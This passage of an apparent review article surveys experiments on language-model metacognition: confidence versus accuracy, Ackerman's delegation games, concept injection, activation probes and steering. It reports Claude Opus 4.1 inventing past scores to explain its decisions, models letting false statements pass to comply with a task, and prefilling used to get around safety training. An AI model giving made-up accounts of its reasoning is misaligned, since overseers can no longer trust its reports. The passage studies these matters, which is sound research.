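Here $M$ is the number of options and $H(p)$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities, which measures how spread out they are. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 97 per cent and the others 1 per cent each. Its consistency is 0.88. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is correct and 0.01 if one of the others is. Questions that a model reliably gets wrong therefore show whether its confidence follows accuracy or consistency.

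Before training, the models' stated confidence correlated with their accuracy at just 0.04. Yax and colleagues then gave each model a small set of trainable parameters and a probe, and trained these to predict the original model's accuracy before it answered. On topics held out of training, the correlation rose to 0.73. Some of this improvement may come from measuring confidence with a probe instead of a stated number, since that change was made at the same time as the training.

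After training, the models' confidence tracked their accuracy more closely on questions similar to the training questions, but tracked their consistency more closely on less familiar ones. After Qwen3.5-9B had trained on medical questions, its confidence on new medical topics correlated at 0.94 with its consistency and 0.81 with its accuracy. It gave high ratings to many questions on which it reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. But when the researchers tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, confidence followed consistency there too. Within the datasets, confidence also followed consistency more closely the further a question was from anything in training.

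Yax and colleagues call accuracy tracking third-person metacognition, because the model learns its own record on a topic much as an outside observer could. They call consistency tracking first-person metacognition, because the model uses a property of its own internal state. They support this by showing that when they moved the probe to the middle of the network, well before the final probabilities, it still tracked consistency but largely stopped tracking accuracy.

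The term "first-person" may be too strong. The experiment shows that the activations carry information about how concentrated the answer will be, but not that the network represents this as a fact about itself. Anyone who can see the model's option probabilities can also calculate its consistency from a single run, so the signal would not pass Song and colleagues' test of privileged access, which allows an outside observer the same amount of computation. A signal of this kind also cannot catch a mistake that the model makes confidently. Yax and colleagues suggest that no internal signal may be able to, since a model can hold a false belief from its training data as firmly as a true one.

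### Why a good decision to delegate proves little

A model can act on its confidence by delegating. Suppose it can answer each question or pass it to a teammate. The model is right on 90 per cent of one half of the questions and 30 per cent of the other half, and the teammate is right on 60 per cent in both halves.

| Policy | Easier half | Harder half | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 90% | 30% | 60% |
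| Delegate everything | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Delegate the harder half | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Delegate only the questions it would get wrong | 96% | 72% | 84% |

The model raises the team's score from 60 to 75 per cent by delegating the harder half of the questions, but this gain may not come from self-knowledge. If every question in the harder half asks for a date, a rule of delegating all questions about dates would also score 75 per cent. A model or a short computer program could follow that rule without any access to its own state.

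To do better, the model would have to choose well within each half, answering the questions it can get right and passing the rest to its teammate. If it did this perfectly, and the teammate still got 60 per cent of its questions right, the team would score 84 per cent. A score above 75 per cent would mean the model was using more than the presence of a date. It might still be using a subtler visible cue, such as how obscure the event is, so researchers have to measure the likely cues and remove their influence from the results.

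### Ackerman's Delegate Game

Researchers test animals for metacognition without verbal reports by letting them skip difficult trials. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapted this idea for 17 models released between February 2024 and August 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The questions came from multiple-choice and short-answer versions of GPQA, a set of difficult science problems, and SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions.

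Each model first took the test on its own. In the game, the prompt began with a made-up record of 50 earlier questions that showed how often a teammate had been right. The model then had to answer each new question or delegate it, aiming for the highest team score, but it never had to state its confidence.

Ackerman measured whether models chose to answer the questions they had got right on their own. The analysis controlled for each question's subject, length, answer type and share of characters that weren't letters, and for people's difficulty ratings of the science questions. For some models, it also controlled for the model's guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer. The result was a partial correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Many models scored above zero, and newer models tended to do better. However, the highest score was 0.3,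 and few models succeeded on all four question sets.

This measure is harsh because a model that acts perfectly on its confidence still scores badly if it is often confidently wrong. Ackerman therefore also compared the decisions with the entropy of each model's original answer probabilities. Most of the models that provide these probabilities delegated more when the probabilities were more spread out. The highest partial correlation was nearly 0.5.

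A model could produce this result without assessing its confidence. When it chooses its next token, "delegate" competes directly with the possible answers, so the model might choose "delegate" simply because no answer has a high probability. To check this, Ackerman had some of the models choose only between "answer" and "delegate", and gave them the question again if they chose to answer. The effect shrank but generally remained.

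Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's score above what the better member could get alone, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. Most teams scored well below their better member. Almost all the models delegated more to a stronger teammate, but some hardly delegated even when the teammate's record was perfect, and the OpenAI models nearly always delegated too little. Models also misused visible cues. For example, several delegated more when the answer was a number, although they had done better than average on those questions.

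When the prompt left room for explanations, Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes made up past scores to explain its choices. It said it delegated one question because it had scored 22 per cent, and answered another because it had scored 64 per cent. Such explanations are poor evidence of what drove the decisions. Ackerman found that, in most cases, delegation tracked the original answer probabilities more closely than stated confidence did, and tracked visible cues less closely than stated confidence did. A study that only asked models how sure they were would have underestimated their ability to judge their own answers.

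### The Second Chance Game

In Ackerman's other game, the model sees a question from the original test and a message that its previous answer was wrong, but it doesn't see that answer. To succeed, it has to work out what it would have said and then give a different answer. This requires both self-prediction and control, which the experiments on self-prediction had not tested.

Models sometimes change their answers for no good reason, so Ackerman also measured how often they did so after a neutral message that their answer had been "lost in transmission". If a model changes 20 per cent of its answers after the neutral message and 60 per cent after being told that it was wrong, the increase is 40 of a possible 80 percentage points, which gives a score of 0.5. The best models scored about 0.5.

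A model could also raise its score by answering at random, picking an implausible option or making its choices noisier. Random answers would be no better than chance on questions the model had originally got wrong, but nearly all the models beat chance. A model that picked implausible options would not favour its original second choice, and added noise would spread out its probabilities. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had results on both multiple-choice sets that none of these strategies could explain.

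Every model was more likely to change an answer it had been unsure of, which fits badly with self-simulation. A model that simulated its earlier answer should fail to change it mainly when it was unsure what it would have said. Unsure answers could change more often if the message merely weakens whichever option the model currently favours, since that would overturn a weak preference but not a strong one.

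### Altering confidence from the inside

The games don't show whether confidence causes the decisions or only accompanies them. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tried to settle this by intervening. They first gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions, of which it got 63.7 per cent right. When they added an option to abstain, it abstained on 56.6 per cent of the questions, but its accuracy on the rest was only 69.1 per cent. The probability it had assigned to its answer in the first round predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty or wording did.

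They then tested Gemma 3 27B, whose activations they could change. They took 25 questions on which the model strongly favoured an answer over abstaining and 25 on which it favoured an answer only slightly, and computed the difference between the two groups' average activations. The model had answered all 50 correctly, so the resulting vector should not simply reflect whether an answer was right. On 500 new questions, Gemma abstained 28.2 per cent of the time without intervention. At full strength, adding the vector reduced this to 7.0 per cent, and subtracting it raised it to 66.5 per cent.

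Kumaran and colleagues conclude that confidence drives abstention. They attribute 67 per cent of the effect to a shift of probability between the real answers and the option to abstain, and 26 per cent to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. Their intervention clearly changes the model's behaviour, but this interpretation is partly circular. Abstaining was option 5 on the same list as the answers, and they built the intervention's vector from the gap between the best answer and option 5. The model abstains when option 5 ranks highest, so almost any push towards or away from that option would seem to work by shifting probability. The vector might encode a tendency to choose option 5 as much as doubt about the answer.

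Their last experiment is harder to explain as a push towards one option. They told GPT-4o to answer only if its confidence was above a threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100 per cent. GPT-4o abstained more often when the threshold was higher and less often when its confidence from the first round was higher, and both had about the same influence. But it abstained far too often. When its confidence was 80 per cent, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only 46 per cent. The same instruction mostly had no effect on Gemma 3, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that best got it to abstain.

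Servajean and Servajean found that models also respond to risk. When a prompt described one of two possible answers as high-risk, the models generally gave that answer less often. In 23 of 27 comparisons, d′ did not clearly change. It would have fallen if the models had switched answers at random, which suggests that they mostly switched answers for which they had weak evidence.

### Confidence as readiness to commit

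A signal can control a model's behaviour well and still be a poor indicator of whether its answers are right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), eight models answered questions and rated their confidence before they knew they could abstain. Each model then saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 AUROC. Token probabilities predicted the choice and correctness about equally well.

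This gap could arise even if stated confidence tracked only correctness. If a model abstains whenever its confidence falls below some level, its confidence will predict abstention better than it predicts correctness. Kumaran therefore removed whatever stated confidence shared with token probabilities in the four models that don't reason at length before answering. The remainder still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance, at 0.49.

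Probes of Gemma 4 31B gave similar results. Immediately after the model answered, and before any mention of abstaining, a probe of its activations predicted its later decision about whether to abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, while the best probe for correctness reached only 0.66. At the end of the question, before the model answered, the AUROCs were 0.68 for the decision and 0.53 for correctness, so most of the information about the decision appears after the model has answered.

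Kumaran also built a vector from the difference between answers with high and low stated confidence, and removed the part it shared with token probabilities. Pushing Gemma 4's activations towards low confidence made the model abstain more often. Pushing them towards high confidence had less effect, perhaps because the model rarely abstained anyway. The vector came from a round with no option to abstain, so this result mostly avoids the circularity in the earlier experiment.

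A stated confidence of 95 per cent may therefore indicate mainly that such a model will stick to its answer. Yax and colleagues found something similar on unfamiliar topics, where confidence followed consistency. This is a serious limitation for a system that has to decide when to check its work, because it most needs to catch the mistakes it would otherwise stick to.

### When monitoring and control come apart

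Models can also respond sensibly to signs of uncertainty that they fail to produce themselves. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026), models with 7 to 15 billion parameters rated their confidence while working through math problems, but their ratings did not reflect their reasoning errors. When the researchers did the monitoring for them, by inserting words expressing uncertainty at the faulty step, the models could often repair it.

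The researchers leave open why the monitoring failed. The models may tend to endorse whatever they have just written, be unable to recognise the error, or register uncertainty internally without expressing it in the rating. The remedy depends on the cause. If the information exists but doesn't reach the rating, a probe could supply it to the rest of the system, though this wouldn't work if the model can't recognise the error.

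*Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) describes the opposite failure, in which models that can correct a false statement often let it pass when it appears in a routine task. The model assigned equal probability to the false text whether or not it went on to correct the error, and its activations at the false statement were nearly identical. The researchers conclude that the model detects the error, but the task pushes it towards compliance before it writes its reply.

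Surprise at a sentence is weaker evidence of detection than this suggests, since a true but unusual sentence would also be surprising. The signal is also first-order, because it concerns a statement in the prompt, not the model's own reliability. Still, the experiment makes it unlikely that the models failed to correct the error simply because they processed the false statement less thoroughly. Better monitoring alone would not fix this kind of failure.

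## Experiments on whether models can detect and report their internal states

A model can base its confidence partly on the question itself, since obscure questions tend to be hard. Researchers avoid this problem with concept injection, in which they add the activation pattern for an unrelated idea, such as bread, that the model can't infer from the text.

### How concept injection works

Lindsey found the pattern for a word by subtraction. For "bread", the model received the request "Tell me about bread", and Lindsey recorded its activations at one layer just before it replied. These reflect the request as well as the topic, so Lindsey subtracted the average activations for the same request about 100 other words. What remains is the concept vector:

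$$v_{\text{bread}} = a_{\text{bread}} - \frac{1}{100}\sum_{w} a_w$$

To inject the concept, Lindsey multiplied this vector by a strength $\alpha$ and added it to the model's activations $h$ at the same layer during a different conversation:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, v_{\text{bread}}$$

In that conversation, a researcher tells the model that they can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half of the trials. After the model's "Ok", the researcher asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. The injection starts just before this question and continues while the model answers.

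Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model answered coherently, reported detecting an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept. The order matters because injection also makes a model talk about the concept. In one trial, the model denied detecting anything, described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", remarked that this was odd, and then reported an injected thought about amphitheatres. The trial counted as a failure because the model could have inferred the injection from its own words.

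### How often Claude noticed

Lindsey tested nine Claude models, the newest being Opus 4.1, from August 2025. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 did best, succeeding on about 20 per cent of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was roughly two thirds of the way through the network. The released models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Models usually didn't notice weak injections, while strong ones dominated the reply, so that a model injected with "dust" described seeing a speck of dust. Sometimes the concept appeared in a denial, as in "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

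A model that raises no false alarms in 100 trials may still raise some in later use. If its true false-alarm rate were 3 per cent, it would have about a 5 per cent chance of raising none in 100 trials. Suppose a model with that rate detected 20 per cent of faults, and faults occurred in 2 per cent of conversations, as in the earlier example. Only about one in eight of its reports would be correct.

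The prompt also helped the models by telling them what to look for, whereas in ordinary use nobody would warn them that their activations might change. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injecting a concept raised the share of yes answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but only 2 of the 50 replies suggested any awareness of the concept.

### Whether injection just makes models say yes

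An injection might make a model more likely to answer yes to any question. To test this, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking 20 questions whose correct answer was no, such as whether penguins live at the North Pole, and found no increase in yes answers. A model might also report detecting a thought because doing so lets it talk about the injected concept, such as bread. In another version of the experiment, the prompt invited the model to discuss any concept if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still reported injections in 18 per cent of 50 trials.

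Other models have done less well on such controls. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, describes an experiment by Victor Godet on a Mistral model. Injection pushed the model towards "yes" about as much when it was asked if it believed that 1 + 1 = 3 as when it was asked about injected thoughts. But Godet found that the model could detect injections better than chance in a task with no yes-or-no answer.

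Questions about penguins and arithmetic are also much less strange than the situation described in the injection prompt. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) used stranger ones. They injected concepts into two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They asked Qwen whether a researcher had injected a thought into a *different* model, whether it now felt as if it had hands, and whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, Qwen reported injections into the other model as often as into itself. At one of the better settings, it claimed to feel hands 29 per cent of the time and agreed about the cow in 16.3 per cent of its coherent replies. It reported injected thoughts in itself more often than it did either of these, so some real detection remains at those settings. At the other layers, much of the apparent detection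 may come from Qwen's tendency to agree with odd claims.

Macar, Lindsey and colleagues argue against the simplest version of this explanation. If a vector triggers detection only because it points towards "yes", the opposite vector should point towards "no". They took pairs of concepts that Google's Gemma 3 27B usually detected, subtracted one concept's vector from the other's, and injected both the difference and its opposite. In 23.3 per cent of the pairs, both triggered detection, which a single direction for "yes" could not explain.

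### Detecting something without identifying it

To succeed in Lindsey's experiment, a model had to report a thought and name it. Lederman and Mahowald scored reporting and naming separately, using 821 concepts. Among replies that made sense, Qwen reported an injection up to 53.9 per cent of the time, depending on the layer, but named the right concept at most 13.9 per cent of the time. For Llama, the highest rates were 31.7 and 12.9 per cent. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, but this was tested in only 30 trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

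Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8 per cent were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3 per cent. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, one would expect more near misses, such as "flour" for bread. Even excluding "apple", Qwen's guesses tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. Lindsey had also noticed "apple" among the false alarms of a version of Claude Opus 4 trained not to refuse requests.

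Lederman and Mahowald then changed how often models identified the injected word without much affecting how often they detected an injection. They replaced the model's "Ok" with the injected word, so that it appeared to have said "Bread" for no reason. This raised correct identification in Qwen by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4. Without an injection, the stray word caused no false alarms, so the models weren't simply reacting to something odd in the transcript. When they stopped the injection at the end of the question, Qwen detected it nearly as often as before, but at later layers it mentioned the concept much less. Correct guesses also came later in the reply than wrong ones. The wrong guess "Apple" typically appeared about 12 words in, and the right word 15 to 43 words in, depending on the layer.

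They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is, and that the continuing injection sometimes pushes them towards the right word. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people who explain their own behaviour by what seems plausible. Macar and colleagues also found that Gemma was best at detecting injections in the middle layers, but became better at naming the concept when the injection was in later layers.

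Suppose a system could detect an internal state but not identify it. It could respond by stopping or by running the task again, but it would have little basis for choosing between, say, looking at an image again and making a new plan.

### Telling an injection from an unusual prompt

A model that reports a change to its activations might only be detecting that something is unusual. Lindsey's design can't distinguish the two, because the model's state is unusual on exactly the trials in which someone has altered its activations. Singh and colleagues separated them by adding a "gaslight" condition, in which they left the activations alone and put a long instruction in the prompt. They told the model, for example, that it couldn't stop thinking about rivers and must bring them into every reply.

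When the only options were "injected" and "not injected", several open models labelled many gaslight trials as injections. Gemma 3 27B never raised a false alarm on ordinary trials and detected 10.9 per cent of real injections, but it reported an injected thought on 48.5 per cent of gaslight trials. These errors are weaker evidence against the models' ability to detect injections than they appear, because a model that has just read that it can't stop thinking about rivers has no accurate option to choose, and "injected" may be the closer of the two.

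Singh and colleagues therefore ran another version with a third option, a manipulated prompt. The table shows Llama 3.1 70B's answers when the researchers presented the task as a conversation.

| What the researchers did | Model answers "nothing" | Model answers "injected thought" | Model answers "manipulated prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
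| Manipulated the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

When the researchers injected a concept, the model usually reported that something had happened, but it was almost as likely to attribute this to the prompt as to the injection. Still, it reported an injected thought more than twice as often after an injection as after a manipulated prompt. The researchers had chosen the layer and strength at which the model detected injections best, which favors the model in this comparison. The model performed near chance when the task was worded as a plain instruction. Qwen3-32B mostly answered that nothing had happened.

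These results weaken the claim that models can recognise interference with their activations, but they don't settle whether Claude can. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models because outsiders have no access to their activations. The best layer for injection also differed. In the main test, Llama 3.1 70B did best with injections at the second of its 80 layers, while Claude did best with injections about two thirds of the way through. An injection as close to the input as Llama's may be hard to tell apart from a change in the words themselves.

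A model that fails the test may still be capable of passing it, and Singh and colleagues think training could probably teach models to separate the two kinds of interference. Training does help with plain detection. Rivera and Africa fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to detect injections, and it detected 95.5 per cent of them with no false alarms. But even a model that passed the three-way test might be using a learned signature of injection, so Singh and colleagues would still want evidence of second-order computation.

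### What happens inside the model

Macar and colleagues looked for the mechanism in Gemma 3 27B. They found that certain features in the later layers, which they call gates, push the model to answer "No" by default. The gates are most active without an injection and weaken as an injection gets stronger, whether the researchers add the vector or subtract it. The gates must therefore receive a signal from earlier in the network that reflects how far the activations have moved.

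A very large number of features in the layers just after the injection probably act together to suppress the gates. Macar and colleagues call these features evidence carriers. Each becomes more active when the activations move in a direction specific to that feature. Some are related to the injected concept, such as a feature for geological terms that responds when the concept is granite, while others respond to surprised interjections in informal text. No small group of them has much effect on its own. When the researchers switched off the evidence carriers for one important gate, that gate's activity roughly doubled.

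The researchers also tested the gates directly. With an injection in progress, Gemma reported one on 39.5 per cent of trials, but this fell to 10.1 per cent when they reset the gates to their values without an injection. When they instead copied the gates' values from a run with an injection into a run without one, the model reported an injection up to 25.1 per cent of the time. The gates had less effect on whether the model could name the injected concept. When the researchers made it begin its answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought", resetting the gates lowered its accuracy at naming the concept from 57.7 to 46.2 per cent.

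This is more elaborate than a rule that fires when an activation vector gets too large, and Macar and colleagues found that vector size did not explain which concepts Gemma detected. The gates also respond to many different concepts, as a representation of "something is wrong with my processing" should. But a detector of unusual *input* could have the same structure. A good test would be to give Gemma one of Singh and colleagues' gaslight prompts and see whether the same gates switch off.

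It is also unclear why a model would have such a mechanism, since nobody injects concepts during ordinary training. Before its assistant training, Gemma reported injected thoughts about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not researchers had injected any. The developers of OLMo 3.1 32B publish versions of the model from each stage of training, so Macar and colleagues could see when detection appeared. It first appeared after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the better one more likely and the worse one less likely. Training on the better replies alone did not produce it. The subject matter of the pairs made little difference, so the cause seems to be the comparison between good and bad replies, but this doesn't explain what the mechanism is normally for.

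### Signals that don't reach the answer

Models may detect more than they report. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. A language model stores intermediate results for the tokens it has already read and reuses them. The researchers injected a concept only while the model was processing an opening exchange with fixed wording, then switched the injection off before asking about it. The model could then detect the injection only through the stored results, because the injection had ended and could not have changed what the model wrote in that exchange.

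The researchers measured the probability that the model would say "yes" instead of collecting its answers. When they only explained the experiment, this probability was 0.2 per cent without an injection and 0.3 per cent with one. They then added a document that explained how a model could use information from its earlier states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability rose to 39.9 per cent with an injection, but only to 0.8 per cent without one. With this description of the experiment, meaningless filler of the same length as the document had only a minor effect.

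To look for signs of detection inside the model, the researchers converted the activations at each layer into word probabilities, as though that layer were the last. After an injection, the model strongly favoured "yes" around layers 58 to 62 of 64, but this preference fell sharply before it answered. Lederman and Mahowald saw the same pattern in their two models. Even on trials where the models denied detecting anything, their middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times as strongly as they did without an injection.

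Assistant training may be responsible, since developers often teach models to deny having thoughts. Macar and colleagues tested this by removing the direction in Gemma's activations that leads it to refuse requests. Detection of fairly weak injections rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, but false alarms also rose, from 0 to 7.3 per cent. They also trained a single vector and added it to the model's activations throughout. On 100 concepts not used in training, this raised detection by about 75 percentage points with no false alarms.

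Detection in Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment depended heavily on the wording. They got some of their best results by asking only whether some concept seemed "particularly salient". The model then distinguished injection from no injection with 68 to 84 per cent accuracy, and did best with the meaningless filler. But a model could answer that question just by detecting that the text seemed to be about cats, which requires no knowledge of its own state. The model did about equally well when the researchers falsely told it in the prompt that they had changed its weights. In Llama 3.3 70B, the informative document *lowered* accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent.

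The answers to the control questions give another reason for doubt. Injection hardly changed the answers to easy factual questions, but it raised the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 percentage points on questions people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. In several conditions, these answers shifted more than the answers about injection did. A model's answers may therefore be easier to shift when it is uncertain, whatever the question is about.

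Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also tested whether the model could identify the concept. They gave it a shuffled, numbered list of nine concepts and read off which number its activations favoured. They measured success as the mutual information between the injected concept $X$ and the predicted concept $Y$:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

This score is 0 bits if the predictions are unrelated to the injections and $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits if they are always right. Without the document, the score was 0.61 bits, which is like narrowing nine equally likely candidates to about six. With the document, it was 1.05 bits, or about four candidates. The best of the 24 prompts gave 1.66 bits, or about three. With that prompt, the model identified "programming" almost every time but never identified "cats" or "bread".

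This seems to conflict with the finding that models detect injections without access to their content. Lederman and Mahowald reply that traces of an injected concept can persist and affect later choices without the model recognising them as signs of an injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this and don't claim to have shown second-order monitoring. The score was also highest with a prompt that left the model no better than chance at detecting injections.

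A harness that reads only the model's output text would miss any signal that fades before the last layer. If a probe supplied that signal, the model's own statements would add nothing.

### Disowning words the model didn't write

In all these experiments, someone asks the model about its internal state. Lindsey also looked for a task in which the model might use information about its state without being asked about it. The experiment uses prefilling, in which a user writes part of the model's reply. People sometimes do this to get around a model's safety training, so it is useful for a model to recognise words that aren't its own.

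Lindsey asked Claude to read a sentence, such as one about a crooked painting, and say what word came to mind. Lindsey then filled in "bread" as Claude's reply and asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually apologised and said it was an accident. But when Lindsey injected the concept of bread while Claude was reading the sentence, Claude more often said it had meant to say "bread". In some cases it also made up a reason why the word had come to mind.

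Injecting the matching concept reduced apologies more than injecting an unrelated one, so a general disturbance can't explain the effect. Injecting "bread" after the prefilled word didn't reduce apologies, which means the model must be comparing the word with activations from before it appeared. The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1, at a layer just past the middle of the network. At the layer where Opus 4.1 best detected injected thoughts, the injection didn't reduce apologies, so the model probably uses different mechanisms for the two tasks.

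The injection is unlikely to have simply made the model misread the sentence as being about bread, which would have made "bread" a natural reply. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy out the sentence correctly. In a related experiment, Claude models could often both copy a sentence and name the concept that Lindsey had injected while they read it. The injection could still have given the model a false impression of the topic, even if the model retained the words accurately.

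This is closer to useful metacognition than answering a question about injected thoughts, because the model uses an earlier state to decide whether to stand by something in its transcript. The injection also shows that this check can fail. Like a person with a false memory, the model accepts the word because the injection altered the earlier state it checks. The model could do all this by checking whether the word fits what was active before, without representing that activity as its own intention.

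### Predicting labels computed from activations

Researchers can also look for self-monitoring without disturbing the model. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted neurofeedback, the technique behind Shea and Frith's proposed experiment, in which people see a reading of their own brain activity. They averaged a model's activations over a sentence to get a vector $\bar{h}$, then measured how far this vector lay along a chosen direction $w$:

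$$s = w \cdot \bar{h}$$

Ji-An and colleagues used a model's activations to score sentences, then labeled those with high scores 1 and those with low scores 0. They showed the model a series of labeled sentences, without explaining the labels, and had it predict the label of a new sentence. They reasoned that the model would have to monitor the activations that determined the labels.

The sentences described good or bad behaviour, such as telling a crying baby that you love her or that you hate her. One of the directions was the one that best separated moral from immoral sentences in the model's activations. The others were the principal components, ranked by how much the activations vary along them. Llama 3.1 8B learned the labels for the moral direction fastest. It learned those for the first few principal components better than those for later ones, but it fell well short of what was possible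 with perfect access to its activations. Ji-An and colleagues concluded that models can monitor a small "metacognitive space" within their activations.

The model can see the sentences, so it could predict their labels without detecting its internal states. If the sentence about the loving parent is labelled 1 and the hateful one 0, the model can work out that 1 means "moral" and label the next sentence by its content. Singh and colleagues removed this clue by shuffling the moral labels before using them to find a direction. The result was still a direction in the model's activations, but it no longer corresponded to morality. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have scored by always giving the more common label.

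That result alone doesn't rule out self-monitoring. A person can notice that she is frightened without being able to report an arbitrary combination of her brain activity, and the same might be true of a model. The second control is a stronger challenge because it uses the same kind of label as Ji-An and colleagues did. Singh and colleagues trained a simple probe to predict the principal-component labels from the vectors for the individual words, before any layer of the model had processed them. The probe did at least as well as the model, so good performance on this task doesn't require access to later activations.

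They found the same weakness in a study of conflicting beliefs. Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, gave models questions with false information in the prompt, for example that the capital of France is Rome. They wanted to know how strongly "Paris" and "Rome" were each present inside the model as it answered. They took the activations from every layer $l$ and every step $i$ of the answer, pasted each into a new prompt that began "Sure, I will tell you about", and let the model continue. The dominance of a belief $b$ in an answer $g$ is the share of these activations that led the model to mention it:

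$$BD(g,b) = \frac{1}{|g|\,L}\sum_{i}\sum_{l}\psi(h_i^l, b)$$

Here $|g|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, $L$ is the number of layers, and $\psi$ is 1 if the belief appears in a continuation and 0 if it doesn't. In a model with 80 layers, a ten-token answer gives 800 sets of activations. If 200 of them lead to a mention of Paris, then Paris has a dominance of 0.25.

The researchers sorted the scores into three groups, showed the model 30 labelled examples, and asked it to predict a new case's group. Singh and colleagues then trained a probe using only the vectors for two names, such as "France" and "Rome". The table gives the results on test sets with equal numbers from each group, where guessing would score 33 per cent.

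| Model and belief | Model's predictions | Probe's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, learned fact | 47% | 49% |
| Llama 3 70B, claim in the prompt | 39% | 51% |
| Gemma 3 27B, learned fact | 45% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B, claim in the prompt | 41% | 50% |

The table shows that the names alone carry enough information to match the model's scores. It doesn't show that the probe learns better than the model, because the probe learned from 450 cases and the model from only 30 examples. Singh and colleagues suggest that a model may have learned more about famous places and that those facts may be harder to change, so that fame predicts which belief will prevail.

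Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They kept the text the same and injected a state that encoded the false answer, and the model's predictions shifted in the expected direction. This shows that the model's reports depend causally on its activations, but not that it monitors the conflict between the two beliefs. If the model was guessing from the names, strengthening its internal representation of "Rome" would also change the guess.

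### Changing an internal state on request

Researchers have studied models' control of their internal states less than their detection of those states. Lindsey asked Claude models to write out a given sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums, and measured how closely their activations matched the concept vector for aquariums. The match was closer than for unrelated words, and closer than when the models were told *not* to think about aquariums. When told not to, most models still represented aquariums more than they would have by default, like people who try not to think of a white bear. Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as a direct instruction, but merely remarking "I often think about aquariums" had much less effect, if any.

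All the Claude models could do this, including those that were poor at detecting injected thoughts. In the older models, the concept was still active at the last layer, as if they were about to output the word. In Opus 4.1 it had faded by that layer, leaving the written sentence unaffected. Lindsey points out that this ability may not require introspection. Models often have to keep a topic active when asked to write about it, and an instruction to "think about" something may use the same mechanism.

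Ji-An and colleagues used their labelled sentences to test whether models can control their activations. They asked models either to write a new sentence that would get a certain label, or to shift their activations towards that label while processing a sentence the researchers had chosen. Models did much better when they wrote the sentence themselves, but that may require only the ability to write a moral or immoral sentence on demand. The smaller effect on sentences chosen by the researchers is more interesting because it can't come from the choice of words, though Lindsey suggests it may be a by-product of preparing to write something similar.

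Four open models showed significant control over their activations in some settings but not in others in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, a stricter version of this test designed to require privileged access. In these experiments, a model tries to raise or lower a score computed from its activations on a series of sentences, and learns the score after each one. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) separates three explanations for a model's success. The model might work out from the scores which kinds of sentence raise or lower them, as any outsider could. It might choose sentences by consulting its own activations. Or it might change how it processes a sentence, regardless of who wrote it.

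Only the last two would involve the model acting on its own activations. To separate them, the researchers can have another model write the sentences and attribute them to the model under test, which then can't have chosen them by monitoring its activations. If the score still moves in the requested direction, either the writing model has inferred what scores well or the model under test is processing the sentences differently. With these controls, the researchers found that models had only a limited ability to control their activations.

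## Shared internal representations and signs of self-monitoring

A system can use information about its own state for coordination only if that information reaches the processes that need it. In the injection experiments, signs of detection often faded before the model answered. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic first looked for representations that many parts of a model can use, and then for signs of self-monitoring among them. They worked mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They study only what these representations do and take no position on whether the model has subjective experience.

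### The Jacobian lens and the J-space

People can usually put a conscious thought into words when asked, so Gurnee and colleagues began with representations that a model is ready to put into words. Their technique, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words a set of activations makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later in the text.

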